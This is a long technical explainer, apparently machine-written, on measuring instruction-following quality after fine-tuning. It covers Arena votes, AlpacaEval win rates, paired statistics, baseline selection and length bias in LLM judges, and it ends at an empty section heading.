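# Reward-model scores and length-controlled win rates as measures of instruction-following quality after fine-tuning

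## What is being measured, and why stand-ins are used

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a user asks in ordinary words, such as answering a question, rewriting a letter, or planning a trip within a budget. After its first stage of training, a model has little of this ability because it has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Developers train it to follow instructions in a later stage called post-training, and then need to know how well that worked.

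A team may have two checkpoints, or saved copies, of one model, the first from before a round of fine-tuning and the second from after. The second scores higher on automatic tests and also writes longer answers. The team must say whether it follows instructions better, but the scores available are almost always stand-ins for human judgement. One is the win rate, the share of comparisons the checkpoint wins when another language model is the judge. The other is the average score its answers get from a reward model, which is trained on human preferences.

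### Post-training in outline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the SFT model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifted the model towards higher-scoring answers. A penalty kept it close to the original SFT model, because a reward model is accurate only on answers fairly similar to those it was trained on.

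The reinforcement-learning step is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which avoids this step by training the model directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently puts in the wrong order. It doesn't need a separate reward model or have to generate new answers during training.

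Developers now chain several such steps. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys pipelines that combine SFT, preference optimisation, reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger teacher. Nearly all such pipelines include a stage that pushes the model towards answers that people, or a model imitating people, preferred.

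### What "better" can mean

Suppose a tenant pastes in a clause from a lease and asks for a two-sentence summary. One answer is five clear, well-organised sentences. Most readers would prefer it to the alternatives, but it breaks the two-sentence limit, which a short program could detect by counting. Another answer keeps to two sentences but gets the notice period wrong. A reader and the program could both overlook the mistake, and the tenant may miss a deadline because of it.

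"Instruction-following quality" can mean that people prefer the answer, that the answer meets constraints that a program can check, or that the answer is correct and useful to the person who asked. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated these separately. Their main measure was how often contractors preferred a model's answers, but the contractors also marked whether each answer met the explicit constraints in the prompt and whether it made things up. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on all of these measures. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, it invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The measures improved together in that project, but they may not in others.

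Usefulness to the asker is the hardest of the three to observe. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers rather than the contractors, and Ouyang and colleagues conceded that a contractor might misread what the customer wanted. People can also overlook factual errors when choosing the response they prefer. In *Chatbot Arena*, a study of the public voting site described below, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students re-judge a sample of comparisons without knowing the models' names, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Site visitors had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B in 81% of these comparisons, while the two fact-checkers preferred it in 89% and 87%. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference between visitors and experts to visitors' mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

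### Human comparison as the reference

A person's choice between two answers is still the usual reference, because most requests to an assistant have no answer key. Nobody can list in advance all the good ways to write a condolence letter, and a hand-written formula for "helpful" would be hard to get right. Comparing answers is also easier than writing or scoring them. A person who could not write a good answer can often recognise the better of two, and different people need not agree on what a "7 out of 10" means.

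Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, collects such choices on the largest scale. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the first answer, the second answer, a tie, or both bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the rankings, and the site draws a new pair of models after each vote. Voters are unpaid. Arena has reported that about 70% of each month's prompts were fresh and that it showed new and highly rated models more often than others. By early 2025 the site had gathered more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

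To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. If models A and B have strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. If one model's strength is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. The formula uses only the difference between strengths, so adding 10 to every strength would not change these chances. Arena's software calculates the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, and the current version also adjusts for style.

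One reason comparisons work better than grades is that graders' standards can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. In the fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In 2024, when the data were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Voters had raised their standards without changing their minds about which model was better. A team that graded its first checkpoint in spring and its second in autumn could therefore mistake stricter graders for a worse model, a problem that side-by-side comparison largely avoids. But a win doesn't show that the answer was good, since a model can win a vote with an answer that the voter would call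 bad.

Arena's voters don't represent the general public. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats Arena as a "silver standard", the largest public record of human judgement but one with its own biases.

Human comparison is slow and expensive. For *AlpacaFarm*, a project to simulate human feedback cheaply, Dubois, Li and colleagues paid crowd-workers 242 dollars to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. At that rate, a team testing twenty checkpoints with different data mixes and learning rates would pay 4,840 dollars and wait days for results it needs the same afternoon. According to the PyPI page for *AlpacaEval*, a widely used automatic benchmark, a thousand human comparisons cost 300 dollars and took a little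 over ten hours of work, while GPT-4 made a thousand comparisons for 13.60 dollars in 24 minutes. Arena is also impractical for daily work. It accepts unreleased models under codenames, but in early 2024 it was collecting only one or two thousand votes a day for all its models together.

### The two stand-ins

AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare two answers, to imitate the Arena voter. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline model each answer the same 805 instructions, and the judge gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means that the judge favours neither model overall. The team would run both checkpoints against the same baseline and see which has the higher win rate, without comparing the checkpoints' answers directly. Because judges tend to favour long answers, AlpacaEval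 now also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

A reward model gives a single answer to a prompt a number, the reward score, without comparing it with another answer. The team averages these scores over a set of prompts for each checkpoint. Under the Bradley–Terry model, here with answers as the competitors, if one answer scores 1 point above another for the same prompt, a person should prefer it about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores can be interpreted this way, because the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set theirs so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. They also used reward scores to choose among SFT checkpoints, much as the team would. After one pass through the training data, their models were already getting worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, which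 is the usual signal to stop. Further passes still raised both the reward score and the human ratings, so the reward score was a better guide than held-out prediction in that case.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

How much to trust either stand-in depends on how closely it agrees with human judgments. Researchers measure this agreement at two levels, which can give very different results.

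Answer-level agreement is how often a judge or reward model picks the same answer as a person in a single comparison. It can never come near 100%, because people disagree. Ouyang's trained contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. On the data behind AlpacaEval, one crowd-worker matched the majority of three others in 65.7% of cases, and a GPT-4 judge matched the majority in 69.2%. A judge with agreement in the high sixties therefore predicts the majority's choice about as well as a single crowd-worker does.

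Model-level agreement is how closely a judge's or reward model's ranking of whole models matches people's ranking. The usual measures are rank correlations, which run from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. Suppose people rank a strong commercial model first, the team's checkpoint from before fine-tuning second, its checkpoint from after fine-tuning third, and an old small model last. The judge puts the same models first and last but swaps the two checkpoints.

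| Model | Rank by people | Rank by judge | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Checkpoint after | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Old small model | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Kendall correlation is based on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. Four models make six pairs, and the rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman correlation uses the squared differences in rank, so one large misplacement lowers it more than several small ones. The squared differences here sum to 2, and for four models Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 2) / 60, or 0.8. If the judge had instead moved the old small model from last place to first and left the others in order, Kendall would have fallen to 0 and Spearman to −0.2.

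A judge's ranking of models can correlate highly with the human ranking and still be wrong about the two models a team wants to compare. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models leaves a Spearman correlation of 0.8. In a ranking of 38, the number that Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues used to compare AlpacaEval with Arena, the same swap leaves it above 0.999. Something similar happened in AlpacaFarm, where the simulated and human rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. People gave a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples a higher win rate than one fine-tuned on 52,000 (44.3% against 40.7%), while the simulated judges reversed the order (36.7% against 39.2%). Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could account for either gap. Development teams usually have to make this kind of comparison, between two fine-tuned versions of one base model.

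A judge that is often wrong about single answers can still rank models correctly if its errors are random. Suppose people prefer one model's answers 70% of the time and another's 60%. If a judge otherwise identical to them flips a quarter of its verdicts at random, the win rates shrink to 60% and 55%, but the order stays the same. Errors that all lean one way do not cancel out like this. AlpacaEval's developers tested a rule that picks the longer answer. It matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, only 3.5 points below a crowd-worker, but when they used it to rank whole models, its Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. The ranking covered only nine models, so neither correlation is precise, as the PyPI page warns, but the gap between them is very wide.

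A reader deciding whether to believe a number for the second checkpoint can start with three questions. The first is which prompts, which judge or reward model, and which baseline model, if any, the evaluators used. The second is what besides quality could have changed the number. Length is the obvious candidate, since this checkpoint gives longer answers. The third is what human evidence supports the measure, whether for single answers or whole models, and whether that evidence covers models as close together as these two.

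## How an AlpacaEval-style win rate is computed

An AlpacaEval win rate can vary with the prompts, the baseline model and the judge, so two published win rates are comparable only if all three match.

### The procedure

AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five older collections: Self-Instruct, Open Assistant, Vicuna, Koala, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. A typical one is "How did US states get their names?" Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up. About a quarter, all from Self-Instruct, originally had separate fields for the instruction and the text to work on, which AlpacaEval's developers merged. Most of the prompts are simple, according to the *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* from Tatsu Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark.

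The evaluated model writes one answer to each prompt. The baseline's answers never change, so the developers generated them once and supply them with the software.

The software then gives the judge the prompt and both answers. Judges tend to favour the answer that comes first, so the software randomises the order. The random choice depends only on the prompt, so on any given prompt the baseline's answer is in the same position for every evaluated model. The bias towards the first answer therefore affects all models in much the same way, and it roughly cancels out over 805 prompts.

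The judge receives the two answers under neutral labels, such as "m" and "M", and is instructed to pick the better one. In AlpacaEval 2, the current version, it replies with only the label of the better answer, which is a single token (a word or piece of a word). The judge computes a probability for every possible token before choosing one, and the software uses those probabilities as well as the reply. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.72 to the evaluated model's label, 0.24 to the baseline's label, and the remaining 0.04 to irrelevant tokens, the preference for the evaluated model is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24), or 0.75. If the two answers are identical, the preference is 0.5.

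The win rate of a model $m$ against a baseline $b$ is the average of these preferences, as a percentage:

$$\text{win rate}(m, b) = 100 \times \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Here $N$ is 805 and $p_i$ is the judge's probability that the evaluated model's answer to prompt $i$ is better. Dubois and colleagues point out that swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%, and that a model compared with itself gets 50%.

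The win rate is the judge's average preference for the evaluated model, not the share of prompts on which the model wins. If the preferences on four prompts are 0.95, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.10, the model wins on three of the four, or 75%, but its win rate is 55% because two of the wins were narrow and the loss was clear.

AlpacaEval's saved files store each preference as a number between 1 and 2, and the software subtracts 1 before averaging. The PyPI page wrongly describes the result as the probability that "output_1", the baseline's answer, is better. On the page's own scale, values near 2 favour "output_2", the evaluated model's answer. Anyone who followed the description when computing the average from the saved files would report a 30% win rate as 70%.

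### From the first version to AlpacaEval 2

The first version of AlpacaEval, from 2023, used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as its baseline. GPT-4, the judge, ranked the baseline's answer against the evaluated model's, and the software recorded a win, a loss or a tie. In January 2024, AlpacaEval 2 began using GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, and replaced the verdicts with probabilities.

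| | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's output | Win, loss or tie | Probability |
| GPT-4's win rate | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Alpaca-7B's win rate | 26.5% | 2.6% |

The main reason for the new baseline was that strong models had almost nothing left to gain against the old one. The Bradley–Terry model shows how much a high win rate can hide. A win rate of $w$ (as a fraction) corresponds to a difference in strength between the model and the baseline of

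$$s_m - s_b = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Raising a win rate from 50% to 55% takes a gain in strength of 0.20, while raising it from 90% to 95% takes 0.75, nearly four times as much. Near the top or bottom of the scale, large improvements therefore add only a few points. AlpacaEval 2 made strong models easier to tell apart, but it lowered the win rates of weak ones, such as Alpaca-7B, a small Stanford model from 2023, to a range where they barely change.

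Switching to GPT-4 Turbo made the judge about half as expensive, and limiting its output to one token cut the cost further. The developers were surprised to find that the single-token reply and the use of probabilities also reduced the judge's bias towards long answers. In March 2024 they made the length-controlled win rate the default, so a score labelled only "AlpacaEval 2" may be either the raw or the length-controlled number.

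### How uncertain a win rate is

The 805 prompts are a sample of what people might ask, and another 805 would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For yes-or-no verdicts and a win rate of $p$, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a 55% win rate on 805 prompts, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 805}$, or about 1.75 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 51.6% to 58.4%. The interval lies above 50%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the model's lead over the baseline. Halving the standard error would take four times as many prompts, or 3,220.

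AlpacaEval 2's preferences can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so they usually vary less than yes-or-no verdicts with the same average. The software computes their standard deviation and divides it by $\sqrt{N}$, which gives a somewhat smaller standard error than yes-or-no verdicts would.

Neither calculation accounts for bias in the judge. If a judge's preference for long answers inflates a model's win rate by 4 points, adding prompts will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the inflation.

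### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

The standard errors of two checkpoints' separate win rates are a poor guide to whether the second checkpoint is better than the first. Suppose a model beats the baseline on 419 of the 805 prompts (52.0%) before fine-tuning and on 443 (55.0%) after. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.75 points. If the two results were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 2.48 points, and a gain of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

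The results aren't independent, because both checkpoints answered the same prompts. On some prompts the baseline's answer is so good that both lose, and on others it is so poor that both win. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by looking at the difference on each prompt. The verdicts might break down like this:

| | After: beats baseline | After: loses to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Before: beats baseline** | 381 | 38 |
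| **Before: loses to baseline** | 62 | 324 |

The checkpoints got the same verdict on 705 prompts, so those prompts don't show which is better. Of the other 100, the later checkpoint did better on 62 and the earlier one on 38. To get the standard error, the team scores each prompt +1 if the later checkpoint did better, −1 if the earlier one did, and 0 if the verdicts matched, then divides the standard deviation of these scores by $\sqrt{805}$. The result is 1.24 points, half what it would be if the two checkpoints' results were independent. The 3-point gain is therefore 2.4 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would rarely produce it.

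Pairing helps more when the two checkpoints get the same verdict on more prompts. If they had differed on 300 prompts, split 162 to 138, the gain would still be 3 points, but its standard error would be 2.15 points. With AlpacaEval 2's probabilities, the team would subtract one checkpoint's preference from the other's on each prompt and proceed in the same way. The team needs the saved preferences for both checkpoints, since the two win rates alone aren't enough for this calculation.

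AlpacaEval's developers used paired tests to find how many prompts are needed to tell models apart. On the first version, 150 prompts were enough for 74 of 78 pairs of models. This is encouraging only for comparisons among models that differ as widely as theirs did, since win rates on that version's short leaderboard ranged from 15% to 95%. The developers also compared the five collections, using 80 prompts from each, and found Self-Instruct the least useful for separating models.

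### Prompts, judges and grading methods

Like AlpacaEval, the widely used benchmark Arena-Hard has a judge compare every model with one baseline, but its prompts are more difficult. Its developers used a language model to select them from prompts that visitors had typed into Arena. The original version has 500 prompts and uses GPT-4-0314, an early release of GPT-4, as the baseline, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*. The judge chooses among five verdicts, from clearly worse to clearly better. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts, of which 250 ask for creative writing.

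Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in several design choices, so comparing their results can't show which choice caused a difference. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the choices separately. They collected answers from 18 models to both sets of prompts, had 12 language models judge the answers, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each ranking and Arena's.

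Arena-Hard's more difficult prompts generally produced rankings closer to Arena's than AlpacaEval's prompts did. This was true for all 12 judges when they picked the better of two answers. The correlation rose from 0.91 to 0.94 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.49 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The results include exceptions when two open models graded answers one at a time, although Gao and colleagues write that Arena-Hard's prompts always did better. Part of the advantage may also arise because Arena-Hard's prompts came from Arena and so resemble the prompts behind the ranking used as the standard.

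The choice of judge mattered more. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for the open model Llama-3.1-70B, 0.88 for GPT-4o, 0.68 for GPT-4o mini and −0.13 for Llama-2-7B, which was no better than a random order. Larger judges were not always better, since Qwen2.5-72B is slightly larger than Llama-3.1-70B but did far worse on these prompts.

Judges can also grade each answer separately, for instance out of 10, instead of comparing two. The table compares four judges using different methods. Each cell gives the correlation with Arena, first on AlpacaEval's prompts and then on Arena-Hard's.

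| Judge | One answer, average score | Two answers, win or lose | Two answers, five verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.73 |

With only 18 models, gaps of a few hundredths could be chance. For the two OpenAI judges, grading single answers worked about as well as comparing two. Gao and colleagues found that it worked much worse for the open models because they gave nearly every answer a similar grade, so the averages hardly differed. The small differences on individual prompts still held some information. When the researchers counted only which model got the higher grade on each prompt, not by how much, Llama-3.1-70B's correlation on AlpacaEval's prompts rose from 0.56 to 0.88.

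Having the judge choose from five verdicts instead of two usually made the rankings worse, especially when the judge was an open model. Gao and colleagues suggest that weaker judges have trouble following the more complicated instructions. AlpacaEval 2's probabilities also distinguish narrow wins from clear ones, but this result doesn't count against them because the judge only has to name the better answer.

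The method of combining the judge's pairwise verdicts hardly affected the ranking. Simple win rates and Bradley–Terry strengths gave the same ranking when every model was compared with every other, and nearly the same ranking when every model was compared with a single baseline. The formula for $s_m - s_b$ predicts the agreement with a single baseline, since a higher win rate always means a higher strength.

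Comparing every model with every other takes 246,330 calls to the judge for 18 models and 805 prompts, with each pair judged in both orders, against 14,490 for grading each answer once. Using a single baseline brings the number of calls down to a similar level and loses little with a strong judge. When the researchers used GPT-4-0314 as the only opponent on AlpacaEval's prompts, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation stayed at 0.91, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 0.90 to 0.86. On a fixed budget, they got better rankings by using more prompts than by making more comparisons on each prompt. All these correlations are for models of widely varying strength, and agreement with Arena drops sharply among closely matched models.

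### Choosing the baseline

Using a single baseline saves money, but some baselines are much more useful than others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai et al., 2026) tested 22 of them on Arena-Hard 2.0. Five open models judged every possible pairing of the 22 models on all 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. This let the researchers treat any model as the baseline, rank the models by their results against it alone, and compare this ranking with the one from the same judge's full set of comparisons.

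The strongest and weakest models made the worst baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, had a Kendall correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, compared with 0.818 for the ranking based on o3, the strongest model. Of the 231 pairs of models, the Gemma-based ranking orders about 5 differently from the full ranking, and the o3-based ranking about 21. A judge's full ranking may itself be wrong, so this test shows only how much information a baseline loses. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Arena's ranking as the standard, and the choice of baseline changed agreement with Arena about as much as the choice of judge did.

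Very strong baselines do badly because they win too often. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. If both of the team's checkpoints lose to the baseline on a prompt, the verdicts don't show which checkpoint did better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. Suppose a share $w$ of all models beats the baseline on some prompt and the only verdicts are win and lose. Two models picked at random then get different verdicts with probability

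$$2w(1-w)$$

A prompt is informative about two models if it gives them different verdicts. If the only verdicts were win and loss, a prompt would be informative for 50% of model pairs when half of the models beat the baseline, and for 18% when a tenth or nine tenths do. The real figures were somewhat higher because there were five possible verdicts, so two models that both beat the baseline could still receive different ones. Averaged over all pairs of models, 61% of prompts were informative with o3 Mini as the baseline, the highest share for any baseline, and 45% were informative with o3.

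Uninformative prompts reduce a benchmark's effective size. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a sign test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two models, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test counts only the informative prompts and compares how many of them each model did better on.

| Split on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | All prompts, if 61% are informative | All prompts, if 45% are informative |
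|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60 to 40 | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65 to 35 | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard's 750 prompts are more than enough to detect a 60–40 split in wins between two models, but too few to detect a 55–45 split, even with the best baseline. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would also be too few if a similar share of them is informative. A statistical test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts. For a 55–45 split with an average baseline, the estimated number drops from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than either benchmark has.

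Two checkpoints of one model may be harder to separate than the models in this study, because their answers are more alike. In the worked example above, 100 of 805 prompts, or 12%, gave different verdicts. At that rate, detecting a 55–45 split among those prompts would take almost 5,000 prompts in total, and the win rates would differ by only a little over 1 point.

A baseline is strong or weak only relative to the models a team is comparing. GPT-4 Turbo was a strong baseline in early 2024, but the best models of 2026 beat it easily. It may still be too strong for small fine-tuned models, as Alpaca-7B's 2.6% win rate shows. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend choosing a baseline from the middle of the group and running a small trial first. In their data, as few as 10 prompts identified the least informative baselines.

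Another recommendation is to avoid using an outside baseline where possible. A team with two checkpoints can have the judge compare them directly, which takes 805 comparisons instead of 1,610, and each verdict then shows which checkpoint's answer the judge prefers. This also avoids assuming that an answer that beats the baseline's would beat any answer that loses to the baseline's, an assumption that judges sometimes violate on individual prompts. However, the result doesn't show how either checkpoint compares with anyone else's model.

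### Different scores under one name

"AlpacaEval 2" doesn't always mean the same thing across papers and leaderboards. Wizwand's *Instruction Following Evaluation on AlpacaEval 2.0 (test)*, a table of results from different papers, has a main column of length-controlled win rates "over π0", a common symbol for a model before the training under study. If π0 has that meaning here, the highest entry, 54.17% from February 2026, is a modest improvement on the model's own starting point. On the official leaderboard, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, a later release of GPT-4 Turbo has a similar score of 55.0%.

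The judge model can also vary. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide from the software vendor Klu, the AlpacaEval software gained an option in August 2025 to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but the results aren't comparable with the published leaderboard. The software's version may matter too. Tatsu Lab's *Releases* lists a bug fix in version 0.6.2, "revert to GPT4 preview 1106", which suggests that an earlier version had switched to a different model.

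The leaderboard appears to be no longer updated. Klu reports that it was last updated on December 27, 2024, and has no models from 2025 or 2026. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, checked the project's files in March 2025 and found the latest change was from the same date. The entries also differ in reliability, because the maintainers rerun only models that reach the top five and use the submitters' own results for the rest.

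Nobody can now reproduce an AlpacaEval 2 score exactly through OpenAI's standard service. AlpacaEval 2 uses the GPT-4 Turbo release gpt-4-1106-preview as both baseline and judge, and OpenAI shut that model down on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. AlpacaEval distributes the baseline's answers, so only the judge is unavailable. OpenAI also plans to retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two obvious replacements, on January 14, 2027.

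A team that wants to rank its checkpoints against older models therefore has to choose a new judge and run it on the older models' answers too. The project's files include those answers, so each older model takes only another 805 judge calls. If the team chooses an open model such as Llama-3.1-70B, it can keep its own copy and use the same judge a year later.

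## Do longer answers win because they are better?

The team's second checkpoint writes longer answers than the first and wins more often. Length bias may explain some of the extra wins, since judges generally pick the longer of two answers, but that correlation alone doesn't prove a bias because longer answers can also be better. When a user asks how US states got their names, a model that explains twenty names gives more of what the user wanted than a model that explains five, and it needs more words to do so. A judge that responded only to quality would still pick the longer answer. Length bias is the part of the preference for longer answers that better quality does not explain, so researchers have to separate the effects of length and quality to measure it.

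### Biased compared with what?

A judge is biased relative to people's votes if it favours long answers more than people do on the same pairs. It is biased relative to quality if it favours them more than their content deserves, and people may have this bias too. For example, experts who checked every claim might prefer the longer answer in 55% of a set of pairs, ordinary voters in 62% and the judge in 70%. The judge would then favour longer answers by 8 percentage points more than voters do and 15 points more than quality justifies, and voters would favour them by 7 points more than quality justifies.

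Which comparison matters depends on what the number is for. The ideal judge for predicting a model's Arena results favors length exactly as much as voters do, and removing that preference would make the prediction worse. But if the team wants to know whether users get more useful answers, the voters' own preference for length is also a source of error, and measuring agreement with votes won't reveal it. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, and that stronger preference was associated with worse scores on the criteria that mattered for safety.

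### Padding an answer without adding to it

The simplest test is to lengthen an answer without changing its content. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that every point appeared twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded answer as better.

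Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). All three judges correctly declared a tie when the two answers were identical.

The test is small and fairly easy. With only 23 answers, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's failure rate runs from about 2% to 27%. The padding made the answers worse, but a judge still passed if it rated the padded and original versions equal. A judge that detects a list repeated in full may also miss milder filler, such as an introduction that restates the question.

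In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran a broader version on five more recent judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so 0 means no preference and +1 means the judge always chose the longer answer. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, Llama's score is a difference of 22 verdicts, but Claude's is a difference of only six, so its apparent preference for shorter answers may be chance.

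Another 25 pairs set a complete answer against a truncated version of it. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude, which gave little or no credit for filler, therefore did reward longer answers when the extra length added content. Stronger judges may not be less biased towards filler, since Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards it more than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

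### When people preferred the shorter answer

Padded answers are artificial, so other tests use ordinary pairs on which people have already voted. They compare how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = \text{Acc}(\text{people preferred the longer answer}) - \text{Acc}(\text{people preferred the shorter answer})$$

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a measure of verbosity bias and found that language-model judges agreed with people less often when people preferred the shorter answer.

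A positive gap is easy to over-interpret. Take 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the longer answer 620 times, and a judge that agrees with them on 660 pairs:

| | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People preferred longer (620) | 450 | 170 | 73% |
| People preferred shorter (380) | 170 | 210 | 55% |

This judge picks the longer answer 620 times, exactly as often as people do, yet it is 17 points less accurate when people prefer the shorter answer. It makes 170 mistakes on the 620 pairs where people prefer the longer answer and another 170 on the 380 pairs where they prefer the shorter one, so its error rate is higher in the smaller group. A second panel of people who disagreed with the first as often as this judge does would show the same accuracy gap. To find out whether a judge favors longer answers more than people do, an evaluator should therefore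 also compare how often each picks the longer answer, or calculate the gap for a held-out person.

The measure also treats an answer five words longer the same as one five hundred words longer, so it doesn't show that a judge may agree with people closely at some length differences and poorly at others. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* recommends reporting the single number together with a plot of agreement against length difference.

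In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already judged and had Gemini 2.0 Flash shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, with instructions to keep the content as intact as possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked that the better answer was still better, and 291 of the original 500 pairs passed. The researchers counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewrite. Counting only initially correct verdicts helps to separate length bias from ignorance, since a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may be making an error unrelated to length.

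| Judge | Correct on original pairs | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.3% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.5% | 41.2% |
| o4-mini | 89.0% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.9% | 22.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 84.9% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7% | 11.2% |

o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, but the rewrite reversed nearly three times as many of o4-mini's verdicts. High agreement with people on ordinary pairs is therefore no guarantee that a judge will resist length.

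Some of the reversals are probably ordinary inconsistency, since across all twelve biases Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. The filtering could have pushed the numbers in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the judges that tended to favour longer answers in Soumik's test, so it may have removed the pairs in which length was most misleading.

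### Separating information from length

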